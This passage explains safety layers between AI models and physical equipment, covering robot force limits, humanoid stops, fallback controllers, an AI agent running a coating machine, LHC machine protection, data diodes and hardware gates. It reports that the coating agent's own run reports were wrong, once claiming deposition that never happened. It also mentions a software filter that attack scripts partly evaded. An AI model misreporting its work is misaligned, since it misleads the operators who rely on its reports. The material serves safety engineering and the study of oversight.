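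These figures are less exact than they look, because an arm's effective mass changes with its posture. In *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2020) moved two common collaborative arms down onto an impact-measuring device and found that the force varied by more than 100 percent depending on where in the workspace the impact happened. Since force in the model is proportional to speed, an engineer who tests only at the most favourable spot could approve a speed more than twice the limit at the worst spot. Measuring wherever the robot could plausibly touch someone is much safer.

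When Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots presented the specification in 2016, she raised the case of a force-limited robot that holds a knife. The specification limits pressure separately from force, but a sharp blade exceeds the pressure limits at almost any useful force, so the designer has to shield the blade or keep people away from it.

### Which parts are physical

Low mass, padding and rounded edges make a robot safer without relying on software. So does a weak motor, which limits the steady force the robot can apply, as the low-voltage supply does in the motor example.

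These measures are not enough for most useful arms, though. An arm that lifts 10 kilograms at a reach of 1.3 metres needs at least 128 newton-metres at the shoulder, so a weaker motor could not do the job. At a point 30 centimetres from the joint, the same torque can produce a force of 425 N, three times the chest's quasi-static limit of 140 N.

Force-limited robots use safety-rated software to monitor force. DGUV explains in its guidance on these robots that force monitoring normally needs safe speed monitoring as well, because the robot takes time to react and stop. It normally also needs safe position monitoring, which can keep the arm away from a person's head and neck. "Safe" describes how manufacturers build and check these functions. Typically, two processors calculate the same value separately and stop the robot if their results differ.

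This software is a supervisor that works much better than a few extra lines in the model's own program, because it runs on separate hardware and checks what the joints are actually doing. It can therefore stop the robot whatever command the model sends. However, someone can still set its thresholds wrong. Many arms estimate contact force from joint torque or motor current after subtracting the expected weight of the load. If a technician forgets to enter the weight of a 4-kilogram tool, the estimate may be off by about 39 N.

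Some robots avoid contact instead of limiting its force. If a robot takes T seconds to stop and a person stands d metres away, its speed toward them must stay below d/T. With a stopping time of half a second and a distance of one metre, the limit is 2 metres a second. But a person who walks toward the robot at 1.6 metres a second covers 0.8 metres in that time, which leaves 0.2 metres for the robot and lowers its limit to 0.4 metres a second. This method works only if the robot detects the person, while a light arm hits with less force even if the sensors miss them.

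### Three ways to stop

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories:

- Category 0 removes power from the motors immediately.
- Category 1 uses the motors to brake the machine and then removes their power.
- Category 2 brakes the machine and leaves the power on, so the motors can hold their position.

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1. After a category 2 stop the drives can still move the machine, so a fault or a bad command could restart it.

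Modern drives usually remove the power with a function called safe torque off. The motor in a typical robot joint has three windings, and the drive's transistors have to switch current between them in a rotating pattern to keep the motor turning. Safe torque off blocks the switching signals, so the motor cannot produce continuous torque. Even if transistors fail and conduct permanently, they can at most jerk the rotor to a fixed position. The function also has no contacts that could weld shut. However, the windings may still carry a dangerous voltage, so an electrician needs to disconnect the supply with a separate switch before touching them.

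Safe torque off doesn't brake the robot, so an arm moving sideways coasts and a raised arm falls. Robot joints therefore often have brakes that a spring closes and an electromagnet holds open, so a loss of power stops the arm instead of dropping it.

A category 1 stop is gentler, but it relies on the drive's ordinary control working for a moment longer. If a faulty drive keeps the arm moving at one metre a second and a timer cuts power after half a second, the arm travels half a metre before it begins to coast. A designer should therefore set the timer only slightly longer than normal braking takes. The learned model should play no part in braking, because it may be the reason for the stop.

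Whether a stop is physical depends on what triggers it. An emergency button wired directly to the drive's safe-torque-off inputs may involve no software. When a safety controller cuts the same inputs because the arm is moving too fast, hardware still carries out the stop, but software triggers it.

### When cutting the power makes a robot fall

A humanoid robot stays upright because its motors constantly correct its balance. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that cutting the power causes a fall that may be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop. Synapticon's *Humanoid Robot Safety*, from a company that sells safety technology for such robots, says that safe torque off, which cuts power to the motors, "doesn't work on two legs".

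A 70-kilogram robot with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor can release up to 618 joules when it falls, almost 400 times the energy that the contact model allowed for the chest. If the robot topples stiffly like a 1.8-metre pole, its head hits the floor at about 7 metres a second. Its legs would probably fold, which changes the speed and direction of the fall but not the energy available.

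A safety controller also has little time to react. Once such a pole starts to topple, its lean doubles about every quarter of a second, so the controller can't shut down the balancing software and then spend half a second selecting a response.

Fail-safe wiring doesn't help a humanoid robot, which needs power, working joints and correct balance calculations to reach a safe state. The protection therefore has to keep a complicated system running during the fault that made the stop necessary.

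Agility Robotics, an American manufacturer, tried a category 1 stop on its humanoid robot, Digit. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, the emergency button leaves the motors powered until the robot can stop without falling over. Digit also received a safety controller that meets performance level d, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. This level allows less than one dangerous failure in a million hours, about the same as SIL 2 for frequent demands.

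Agility Robotics says in *Built for the Real World* that even these measures could not guarantee the safety of people nearby, so every Digit it had deployed worked behind physical barriers. A fall behind a barrier is acceptable as long as the barrier is strong enough and nobody is inside it.

### Sitting down as a safe state

In September 2026, Agility unveiled Digit 5, which it designed to work near people without barriers. The robot looks for people and can avoid them, stop or sit down. A seated robot has a much wider base and a low centre of mass, so losing power should do far less harm than when it is standing and could fall. This protection depends on the robot having enough time and space to sit.

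Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that Agility's Digit 5 humanoid uses AI algorithms and new sensors to detect people, and that a software-based safety mechanism controls its response. If a learned model has to detect the person, part of the protection has the same weakness as the model it is meant to limit. British nuclear regulators' cautious assumption that such a model has a failure probability of 1 would give the detector no credit. An independent scanner that measures distance without recognising people would be easier to justify, although it would also stop the robot for a passing trolley.

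A robot with a jammed knee may also be unable to sit, and someone may be standing just behind it. Digit 5 can lift about 23 kilograms, and the load will affect its balance on the way down. In *Physical AI Safety*, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) argues that engineers must define approved exit states for autonomous robots, so that withdrawing permission triggers the right response for the situation. For a humanoid carrying a heavy box, that may mean putting the box down first.

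The public evidence for Digit 5 comes mostly from its maker. In *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, Tangermann (2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees as a person comes around a corner. The video shows that the robot can make this movement, but one staged encounter is almost no evidence of how often it would fail to detect someone.

Agility's operating record can't settle the question either. Claims Journal reports that its robots have worked more than 65,000 hours at customers' sites. Even if none of them failed dangerously in that time, we could say with 95 percent confidence only that the rate of dangerous failures is below about one in 22,000 hours. Performance level d requires a rate at least 46 times lower. The earlier robots also worked behind barriers, so their record, like the Therac-20's, partly reflects that protection.

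Agility's reason for removing the barrier is understandable. Its chief business officer, Daniel Diez, told Claims Journal that a warehouse cannot surround each of 150 robots with plexiglass walls. But the change replaces a physical limit with one that depends mostly on software, and people need evidence that they can trust the new system as much as they could trust the wall.

Synapticon's *POSITRON Whitepaper* proposes a different, three-tier arrangement. The lowest tier provides hardware-level safety for the movement of more than 50 joints, so the scheme does not depend on a single decision to cut the power. This is promising, but a tier that coordinates that many joints is far more complex than a contactor and much harder to test.

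### A standard still in draft

The existing standards did not fully cover these machines. BSI, the British standards body, explained in the proposal for a new standard that ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks created when a robot moves around. The standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that balance actively, and the one for service robots does not cover industrial workplaces.

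The new standard ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, defines such a robot as one that needs active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The definition covers humanoids, four-legged robots and balancing machines on wheels.

ISO lists the document as a committee draft under consultation, so further rounds of comments and votes remain before publication. Novanta, a component manufacturer that takes part in the working group, says development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would mean publication in mid-2028. DIN, the German standards body, records a parallel European project that began in January 2026.

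The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it will not cover a humanoid in a home kitchen. It also leaves out nuclear environments and dangerous loads such as molten metal. A second part will cover integrating these robots into particular applications.

Keeping humanoid robots at a distance from people will probably not be enough as a general rule. Melonie Wise, a robotics engineer who worked on Digit, told Tech Briefs that warehouse robots stay safe mainly by not touching anything, but humanoids are valuable because they can touch things. A humanoid that hands someone a tool needs a limit on contact force as well as a safe way to stop. The force limits for robot arms are a good starting point, but they don't cover a 70-kilogram robot falling on someone.

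### Handing over to a conventional controller

A robot with a bad model can keep working instead of stopping. In *Synthesis of Deep Neural Networks with Safe Robust Adaptive Control*, Heydari Shahna and Mattila (2025) tested such a system on a heavy wheeled machine. The system disables a neural network and lets a conventional controller continue the work, an idea they took from ISO/IEC TR 5469, the technical report on AI and functional safety. The paper mostly gives the machine's mass as 6,000 kilograms, but one passage gives 4,836.

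The machine steers by turning the wheels on its two sides at different speeds. Each side has its own small network with five hidden layers, which takes a desired wheel speed and outputs a speed for the electric motor that powers the hydraulics. The researchers trained the networks on a million pairs of measured wheel speeds and motor commands. In operation, the networks receive only the desired speed, so they cannot correct wheels that run too fast or too slowly. They are accurate as long as the machine behaves as it did during training.

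A safety layer compares the actual speed with the desired speed. In the main test, the permitted error in metres a second was

0.02 × e^(−0.35t) + 0.02

where t is the time in seconds since the start. The limit is 0.04 at first, when the machine is getting up to speed, and soon falls to about 0.02. If the error reaches the limit, the layer switches the network off and the conventional controller on. The switch latches, so the network stays off for the rest of the run even if the error disappears.

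The conventional controller corrects more strongly as the measured error grows. Its error limit is wider, and falls from 0.1 to about 0.04 metres a second. If the error exceeds this limit too, the software shuts the machine down.

Heydari Shahna and Mattila first tested the two controllers separately on a circular path with a radius of about 6 metres. The network stayed within its narrow limit for all 200 seconds. The conventional controller was less accurate and overshot the desired speed by about 0.03 metres a second at the start. But it stayed within its wider limit, even after the researchers raised the motor commands by 8 percent.

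They then tested the controllers together on an S-shaped path and raised the commands by 15 percent after 82 seconds. The network's error passed its limit, and the conventional controller took over. The machine was following the desired speeds again by about 84 seconds and completed the 180-second run without a shutdown. The paper gives the time of the switch as about 80.001 seconds, which is before the disturbance that caused it, so at least one of these times must be wrong.

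The result shows that the handover can work, but the test was mild. The left wheels were moving at about 0.15 metres a second, so a 15 percent disturbance was only 0.023 metres a second, barely more than the limit. A disturbance of 8 percent would probably not have triggered the switch on that side. The researchers also prove mathematically that the machine remains stable after the handover if the disturbance is bounded, but they acknowledge that the motors cannot correct a large enough disturbance.

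Both safety layers and the latch are software. They rely on the same wheel-speed sensors as the conventional controller, so a wrong sensor reading can affect the protection and the backup together. In the published algorithm, a shutdown means that the program stops producing motor commands. The drive might keep following the last command it received and leave the wheels turning, so the machine still needs a separate way to remove the power. *Robust Deep Learning Control with Guaranteed Performance* (Heydari Shahna, 2025), the doctoral thesis that includes this work, notes that heavy machines still rely heavily on human supervision.

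A speed error is also a poor measure of danger to people. If the machine pins someone against a wall while moving at 0.15 metres a second, the contact model gives a force of about 900 N on the person's chest by the time the machine has slowed by 0.02 metres a second, ignoring the push from the motors. The safety layer then switches to the conventional controller, which treats the person as a disturbance and drives the wheels harder. The shutdown follows at about 1,250 N, more than four times the transient limit. A pressure-sensitive bumper wired to the drive's safe-torque-off inputs would respond at the first touch, though the machine would also need brakes to stop before it crushed anyone.

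## AI agents operating a coating machine and particle accelerators

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses software tools to call, reads the results and decides what to do next. An agent that operates laboratory equipment often writes a whole procedure, which other programs then carry out for an hour or more. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026) let an agent run a machine that coats glass with layers a few nanometres thick. Nearly all the protection on this machine is in its control software. Large particle accelerators, where researchers have also begun to use learned models, have a separate protection system that can remove the beam in less than a millisecond.

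### A recipe for an X-ray mirror

No single material reflects X-rays well when they strike it head-on, so mirrors that must do this are made of many pairs of thin layers, with each pair reflecting a little. The reflections add up only at a wavelength and angle that depend on the thickness of one pair, called the period. The agent had to deposit 30 pairs of ruthenium and carbon with a period of 6.85 nanometres.

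The machine is a magnetron sputtering system. An electrical discharge in low-pressure gas knocks atoms off a solid target, and the atoms settle on the glass. A holder carries the glass from the ruthenium source to the carbon source and back, and a shutter opens at each source for a set time. According to the laboratory's records, carbon built up at 0.0403 nanometres a second, so a layer of 5.377 nanometres needed about 133 seconds.

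The agent wrote these times into a recipe in the machine's own programming language. A workstation reads the recipe and sends short sequences, such as opening the shutter for a given time, to separate motor controllers. The controllers run these sequences because a Windows computer cannot keep time accurately enough.

### What stands between the agent and the machine

The agent could reach the machine only through a fixed set of 17 tools, each with a defined form of request. Twelve of them only read information. Four more check, upload, start or abort a recipe. The last sends a command directly to a device, and the agent's access key did not cover it. Five mechanisms in the control software enforce this:

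1. The agent server starts only if the software licence includes it.
2. Each access key carries a permission tier: Read, Recipe or Manual.
3. A ceiling for the whole installation can lower the tier of every key.
4. The server checks each incoming command against the tier of its key.
5. Interlocks block forbidden actions on what Penkov and colleagues call the "hardware thread".

Despite its name, the hardware thread is software, one strand of a running program. Its interlocks block the same actions whether they come from the agent or from the operators' control panels. The agent cannot override them by persuasion, but a fault in the control program could both cause a bad action and disable the interlock against it.

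The clearest separation is in the vacuum system. A programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer, runs the pumps, and the workstation can read their state but not command them. According to the paper's text, the same is true of the gas supply, but its diagram shows that both the controller and the workstation can reach the gas system, and the agent's recipes opened gas valves. Even the vacuum controller runs a program. The machine may well have hardwired cut-outs, such as one that shuts off the power supplies when cooling water stops, but the paper describes none, and Penkov and colleagues place the boundary "in the software that already controls the hardware".

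A validator checks a recipe's form before it reaches the machine. It did not check the names of power-supply parameters, so the agent's first recipe on the real machine paused when a driver rejected one of them. The agent can also test a recipe on an emulator, a program that imitates the machine, but none of the five mechanisms requires this.

The emulator read the same configuration file as the real machine, and that file had the argon and nitrogen valve labels swapped. Recipes that worked in the emulator would have opened the wrong valve in the laboratory. No software check could detect the mistake because they all relied on the same labels. A person found it while preparing the gas instructions. The emulator also opened the throttle valve fully in response to a command that left the real valve nearly closed.

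### Safe runs that made bad mirrors

In the first real run, the discharge never started and the agent deposited nothing. At the start of the second, the operator forgot to load the glass, and the machine completed the recipe on an empty holder because it has no sensor to detect missing glass. Four later runs produced mirrors, which the researchers measured with X-rays. Before the agent started, they had set a limit of 3 percent on the error in the mirrors' period.

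| Run | Carbon time per layer | Measured period | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 133.4 s | 8.254 nm | 20.5% |
| 3 | 133.4 s | 8.191 nm | 19.6% |
| 4 | 103.6 s | 6.695 nm | 2.26% |
| 5 | 103.0 s | 6.796 nm | 0.79% |

The first two mirrors failed because the carbon source was depositing about 30 percent faster than the records indicated. From the X-ray results, the agent calculated a new rate of 0.05516 nanometres a second and a delay of 6.07 seconds before each layer began to grow:

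carbon time = 5.377 / 0.05516 + 6.07 = 103.55 seconds

The next mirror was within the limit, and a second correction brought the error below 1 percent. This shows that the agent could use measurements to correct a consistent error, but only for one pair of materials in one chamber. The researchers also planned to deposit a coating from a recipe written by a person for comparison, but did not.

The recipes for all four mirrors passed every safety check and ran to the end without an alarm. Penkov and colleagues acknowledge that their safety layer has no model of the deposition process, so it cannot detect a bad exposure time. A limit on layer thickness would not have helped if the software had calculated the thickness from the same outdated rate. The operator, not the machine, enforced the written limits on thickness, run time and the rise of power to a target.

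Only a measurement of the finished mirror could reveal the error, and this measurement had to be as independent of the agent as a cut-out is. A person entered every result into the laboratory's electronic notebook, and the agent's user account could not change the entries. This was sensible because the agent's own reports contained mistakes. After the first run, for example, it reported depositing part of a layer when there was nothing on the glass.

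### An abort that takes half a minute

Penkov and colleagues list 16 defects that the agent's runs exposed, several of which involve stopping the machine. When a fault paused a recipe, no valve closed and the gas kept flowing, because nobody had defined a state for the machine to hold. An abort took about 30 seconds to shut the machine down, and a message box on the operator's screen could delay the abort until someone dismissed the message.

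The agent could also be wrong about whether a command had worked. The tools report success as soon as the control software accepts a request, even if an interlock then refuses it, so the agent has to read the machine's state afterwards. In the first run that reading was out of date, and the agent could not see that the power supplies were delivering no voltage.

Nobody tried to break the safety layer, so the coating experiment shows only that the layer worked with an agent that was not trying to defeat it. Penkov and colleagues contrast this with another group's software filter for a trapped-ion machine, which its developers attacked with 1,932 scripts and found they could partly evade. Penkov owns the company that sells the control software, but the long list of the software's defects makes the account more credible.

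Software protection may be a reasonable choice for the coating machine. A bad recipe like the agent's wastes about an hour and a half and a piece of glass, whereas a mistake on an accelerator can cause much greater losses in much less time.

### The beam permit

At full design energy, each of the two proton beams in CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometre ring near Geneva, stores 362 megajoules. *Machine Protection* (2016) compares this to the energy of a 200-metre train travelling at 155 kilometres an hour, or of 15 kilograms of chocolate. The chocolate is harmless because it releases its energy slowly, whereas the beam can release its energy within one turn of the ring. According to simulations in *Machine Protection, Interlocks and Availability* (2017), the beam would go through a 20-metre block of copper. Schmidt (2016), in *Machine Protection and Interlock Systems for Circular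 Machines*, warns that a single accident could stop such an accelerator for years.

Wenninger (2016), in *Machine Protection and Operation for LHC*, describes the system that prevents this. A permit signal travels around the ring through 17 controllers, each of which passes it on only while the equipment connected to it signals that conditions are safe. The 189 inputs cover about 4,000 beam-loss monitors, the magnet circuits, vacuum valves, doors and the operators' inhibit buttons. If any input switches off, the permit signal stops and the dumping system removes the beam. A cut cable has the same effect, as in the loop that holds a motor's contactor closed. Each beam has two loops that run in opposite directions, so a request to dump always reaches the dumping system by the shorter route.

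The whole process takes up to 270 microseconds, or about three turns of the beam. Fifteen fast magnets kick the beam out of the ring, and other magnets spread it across a 10-metre carbon block, because a concentrated beam could drill a hole several metres deep into the block. A language model that takes one second to answer would be too late, since the beam makes about 11,000 turns in that time.

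Dumping the beam has dangers of its own. The fast magnets need 3 microseconds to reach full strength, so they must fire during a gap of that length in the beam. If they fire at another time, they sweep protons across the machine. CERN's engineers estimated that this would happen about once a year and placed large absorbers, which need no signal to work, in the protons' path.

Protective systems can also conflict. If someone enters the tunnel during operation, the access system moves heavy stoppers into the beam's path. *Risk and Machine Protection for Stored Magnetic and Beam Energies* (2016) explains that a circulating beam would hit these stoppers and damage the LHC. The access system therefore also triggers a beam dump.

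### Keeping the protection out of reach

A permit loop is of little use if an operator or a program can raise its thresholds. At the LHC, changing a critical setting, such as the threshold of a loss monitor, requires a digital signature that only authorised experts can create. A model with an ordinary operator's access could therefore steer the beam badly but could not raise the loss monitors' thresholds to allow it.

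Staff do have to ignore some inputs while they set up the machine. CERN allows this only while the beam is too weak to damage copper, and the system checks the beam's intensity and energy itself. The permitted number of protons falls with the energy E in proportion to E^−1.7. Between injection at 450 gigaelectronvolts and the full 7,000, it falls by a factor of

(7,000 / 450)^1.7 ≈ 106

The limit of 5 × 10¹¹ protons at injection thus becomes about 4.7 × 10⁹, less than a twentieth of one normal bunch. This was too low for the instruments that measure the beam's position, so CERN introduced a looser limit for set-up work. The bypass still has its own interlock, since the system stops ignoring inputs once the beam exceeds the limit.

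The LHC also has a software interlock system that compares data from about 2,500 devices and can request a beam dump. It takes seconds to react, so it can't replace the permit loop. But it can detect combinations of conditions that no single input would reveal, and staff can quickly add a new test when they find a new problem.

### The price of a false alarm

Any of 189 inputs can stop the LHC's beam, so a false alarm from any one of them stops it too. If each input gave one false alarm every ten years, the LHC would lose its beam needlessly about 19 times a year. Wenninger reports that in 2012 the protection system ended about two thirds of the high-intensity fills, the periods in which the same beam circulates. Faults in the protection system itself caused roughly 14 percent of all beam dumps, most often because radiation disrupted the electronics that guard the magnets. Collisions lasted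 six hours on average, although eight to twelve would have been best for research.

This was probably worthwhile, as no failure that led to beam loss had damaged any component. Some accelerators can reduce the beam instead of stopping it. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (Carrone, 2016) describes an X-ray laser at SLAC in California whose protection system can lower the rate of beam pulses. It can never raise the rate above what the operators requested, so a mistake in the protection system cannot produce more beam than they wanted.

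The LHC's good record covers only beam losses. In September 2008, before it had collided any beams, a faulty joint between two magnets released about 600 megajoules of magnetic energy and damaged 700 metres of the accelerator. There was no beam in the machine at the time, so removing one could not have helped. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) notes that far more helium escaped into the tunnel than the earlier risk analysis had considered credible.

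### Learned models that tune accelerators

Researchers have so far given learned models control of ordinary operating settings, usually only a few. In *First Experimental Demonstration of Reinforcement Learning-Based Tuning*, Haj Tahar, Joho and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network directly on a cyclotron, a circular proton accelerator, at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland. The network could change 14 settings every 10 seconds: the currents in the main coil and twelve correction coils, and one accelerating voltage. The researchers had already worked out by hand how far the main coil current and the voltage could move without setting off an interlock.

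They also trained the network with a weak beam of 20 microamperes. At the machine's final energy of 72 million electronvolts, the beam power is

72,000,000 volts × 0.00002 amperes = 1,440 watts

compared with 144 kilowatts at the 2 milliamperes that operators used to set up the machine. The low current limits the harm from every mistake, including those that no interlock detects.

The researchers added software interlocks to the accelerator's standard protection. If the beam became unstable or losses rose too high, the software restored the last working settings. If that failed, it took control away from the network until the beam had been stable for at least 40 seconds. Training caused no interlock events in one of the five configurations tested, but in another it caused 51 in 7.8 hours, or about one every nine minutes. Such frequent demands make a cut-out less dependable over a year. Once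 trained, the networks ran overnight without triggering any interlock. One of them also worked at up to 800 microamperes without causing a trip, although the random starting settings in these tests sometimes caused one.

At CERN, a learned controller tunes the Proton Synchrotron, one of the accelerators that supply the LHC. It has been available to run without an operator since March 2025. *Reinforcement Learning applied to Optimization of LHC beams* (Wulff and Lasheen, 2026) describes how it adjusts the splitting of each proton bunch into three. It can change two phases by up to 10 degrees per step and one voltage by up to 2 percent. These limits are part of the controller's own software, so they are not independent of it. But none of the three settings is part of the machine protection, and a small error would probably produce uneven bunches. The resulting beam, like the first X-ray mirrors,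 may be safe but unfit for its purpose.

### Language models in the control room

A language-model agent can reach much more of an accelerator than these controllers can. The Advanced Light Source (ALS), an electron ring in California that produces X-rays for more than 40 experimental stations, has over 230,000 control-system channels. In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments* (2025), Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues asked an agent there to measure how the beam's size depends on the gaps in certain magnets. The agent found the right channels, wrote a script and moved each gap through its range and back. Preparation took a few minutes instead of several hours.

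An operator had to approve every command that changed something. *Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025) describes the software behind the agent in more detail. The software separates programs that only read data from those that can act on the machine. Facilities can also list the channels an agent may write to and set a range for each. These safeguards are supervisors. The agent otherwise works under the same constraints as a human operator, so whether it can change a protection setting depends on how well the facility guards that setting against its own staff.

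Supervisors are useful even where the agent has no access to the machine protection. Any loss of beam at the ALS causes a delay of at least 30 minutes and interrupts dozens of experiments. Machine protection that works perfectly prevents damage but not this delay, so it helps if supervisors catch bad commands earlier. Keeping the agent off the machine also avoids the delay. In *Autonomous discovery of accelerator commissioning algorithms*, Hellert (2026) had an agent write and improve start-up procedures for a new ring, but tested them only in simulation.

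In *Lightfall*, Pandolfi, Guenzing and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that moves motors and detectors at one of the ALS's experimental stations. The agent asks a person to confirm large movements, but they state explicitly that neither it nor its tools are part of the system that protects people and equipment. The motor controllers, with their end stops, and independent radiation-safety hardware provide that protection. Both block unsafe commands, whether from a person or a language model.

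These limits don't block a command just because it goes to the wrong device. When a scientist asked the same software for a new control panel, the agent connected one control to the wrong motor without flagging any doubt. The scientist noticed and corrected it. An end stop would not have been triggered, since the wrong motor can move within its permitted range.

Du, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, advise against relying on an agent to respect physical limits. At their own facility, the Advanced Photon Source near Chicago, one set of tools sends every agent command that changes a device through a queue that runs one operation at a time. If a scan is in progress, the queue rejects the command, so the agent cannot move a motor during a measurement. But the queue can't detect commands from another program or from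 an operator using a separate control panel. A limit switch wired to the motor's drive would stop the motor at the end of its travel, wherever the command came from.

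## Digital gates and separate supervisors between a model and its equipment

A limit switch can't check whether a movement within its range makes sense, so designers can add digital hardware or a second program between the model and the equipment. These designs differ mainly in how much of the model's output they let through. A one-way data link lets none of it reach the equipment. A programmable gate passes a command only when certain conditions hold, while the Simplex architecture normally passes every command and takes over when the equipment gets close to a dangerous state.

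### A link that carries data one way

Many models don't need to control anything. A model that predicts when a pump will fail only has to read the pump's temperature and vibration. A data diode passes these readings to the model but leaves it no path to send a command back.

A data diode usually works with light. An ordinary fibre-optic link has a light source and a light detector at each end. In a diode, the plant's end has only a source, such as a laser, and the model's end has only a detector. The detector cannot transmit, and no second fibre runs the other way, so even an attacker with full control of the model's computer can't use the link to reach the plant. A firewall can also restrict traffic to one direction, but it relies on software and settings, which someone can change or get wrong.

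The missing return path makes ordinary file transfers difficult, because a receiving computer normally confirms each piece of a file and requests any that went missing. Manufacturers therefore put a small computer on each side of the diode. The one in the plant sends the data without waiting for an answer, and the other reassembles it. Numbering the packets lets the receiver detect gaps, and sending everything twice fills most of them. If the link loses one packet in 10,000 at random, it loses both copies of a packet only about once in 100 million. But an overloaded receiver may drop both copies, just as two identical cut-outs may fail together, so the second copy helps less than this figure suggests.

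Power stations and other plants typically use diodes to copy their historian, the database of past measurements, to an office network. Engineers and models can then work with the copy. Altering the copy may mislead its readers, but it doesn't change the plant's own records.

A data diode protects only the connection it sits in. Software updates still have to get into the plant, often on a memory stick or through a separate supervised connection, and a harmful file can take the same route. A diode that lets data flow only out of the plant also does not keep that data secret.

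### What the joint guidance recommends

The US cybersecurity agency CISA, Australia's cyber security centre and partners including the FBI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* on December 3, 2025. The voluntary advice, from nine government agencies in seven countries, covers AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical processes. It recommends that plants push data out to AI systems without giving those systems lasting access to the plant's network. It also recommends that data that has to reach business networks pass through one-way transfers and storage areas that staff audit.

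The main text doesn't mention data diodes, so an operator could follow its advice with software alone. That would cost less but have the same weakness as a firewall.

According to CISA, language models typically belong on business networks, where they can work with exported data. A diode suits this use well, but it cannot separate a model from the equipment when the model runs inside a controller, as some small predictive models do. CISA also advises that language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions for a plant.

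For models that control equipment, the guidance recommends limiting active control without a person in the loop, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. It also recommends setting thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. As operators gain experience, the guidance adds, they can move from fixed software thresholds to detecting unusual patterns. Pattern detection may catch subtler faults, but fixed thresholds are far easier to test, so it would be safer to use both.

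A model behind a diode can still affect the plant through a person who acts on its output. That person needs to know how often the model is right. Suppose a model examines 1,000 generators, of which 10 will fail within a month. It correctly flags 9 of those 10 and wrongly flags 5 percent of the healthy ones. The operators get about 50 false alarms and 9 real ones, and may start to ignore them all. If they trust the model too much, they may skip maintenance that a machine needs. CISA suggests that staff check a model's advice against other evidence, such as vibration and voltage readings or their own senses.

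Some designs separate a model's advice from the safety system without using a diode. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a model that predicts how hydrogen would spread and shows the result to operators in a refuelling control room. A conventional safety controller runs the emergency shutdown independently, so a wrong prediction could mislead the operators but could not disable the shutdown.

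### Tokens that a chip can check

A model that flies a drone has to send commands, so the drone's designers must let some through. *Hardware-Enforced Semantic Coordination for Safety-Critical Real-Time Autonomous Systems* (Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi, 2026) proposes a gate for groups of drones and other autonomous vehicles. The gate would be built on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits an engineer configures by loading a file. A suitably designed circuit takes a known time for each step, while a busy computer may deliver a message late.

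Language models, planning programs and human operators would all work above this chip and suggest actions. For each suggestion, the software would send the chip a short token. It can contain:

- the topic and the agent that sent it
- a confidence level
- the time of creation and how long the token stays valid
- a priority

The full reasoning stays in the software, while the chip applies rules in the style of a Petri net, a diagram in which an action can happen only after all the tokens it requires have arrived.

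In a hypothetical example, a group of search drones may descend only if two of them report the same survivor with at least 80 percent confidence, the reports are less than half a second apart, and a person has approved the descent. The reports and the approval reach the chip as tokens. The chip discards expired tokens and passes the command once the set is complete. No program can skip the approval, provided that every route to the motors runs through the chip.

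Borghoff and colleagues argue that real-time autonomous systems fail mainly because their components interact badly, rather than because the components reason badly. They give no data for this, and it is doubtful as a general claim. Still, such faults can kill, as they did in the Therac-25 accidents in Tyler, Texas. A gate that required matching tokens for the beam settings and the turntable would have kept the beam off.

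The proposed gate checks a token's fields but not whether the suggestion behind them is right. A model that mistakes a red rucksack for a survivor can send a fresh, correctly formatted token that reports 95 percent confidence. Asking for a second drone's report may not help if both drones run copies of the same network.

### The analogue layer and what exists so far

Borghoff and colleagues place a physical safety layer below the chip, close to the motors. It clamps motor commands, limits thrust and can override everything above it in an emergency. They describe it as "analog or embedded", so parts of it might run software.

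A clamp on thrust works like the cap on current in the robot arm, but a drone needs a lower limit as well as an upper one. A 2-kilogram drone needs about 20 newtons of thrust to hover. If a circuit caps the thrust at 30 newtons, the drone can accelerate upwards at no more than about 5 metres per second squared. The cap doesn't stop the model from commanding zero thrust, which would make the drone drop. With a minimum of 15 newtons, the drone would fall more slowly but still reach about 7 metres per second after three seconds, ignoring air resistance. A higher minimum would make it hard to land. The clamp therefore limits how violently the drone moves, but preventing a crash also requires a system that measures its height.

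Nobody has shown that the whole design works. The paper contains no complete FPGA prototype or measurements, and no synthesis results to show whether the rules fit on a real chip. The researchers have published a software version of the coordination rules. In an earlier design of theirs, analogue circuits could veto a motor command, but when a circuit forced one vehicle to abort, the others continued their tasks. The researchers would like the vehicles to reassess the mission together, but say that doing this within strict time limits is an open problem.

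They also leave open how to change the rules during a mission. If a rule requires tokens from four drones and one has crashed, the gate blocks the action permanently. Engineers could write rules for every such case in advance, or let someone load new ones in flight. Loading rules in flight is more flexible, but anyone who can do it can also remove the protection, so the chip would need something like the digital signatures that protect the LHC's critical settings.

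### Two controllers and a switch

The Simplex architecture dates from the 1990s, when engineers wanted to test new controllers on critical equipment without relying on them. It has three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple controller that engineers trust, and a supervisor that switches control between them. Unlike the latch on the heavy wheeled machine, the supervisor can return control to the high-performance controller once the danger has passed.

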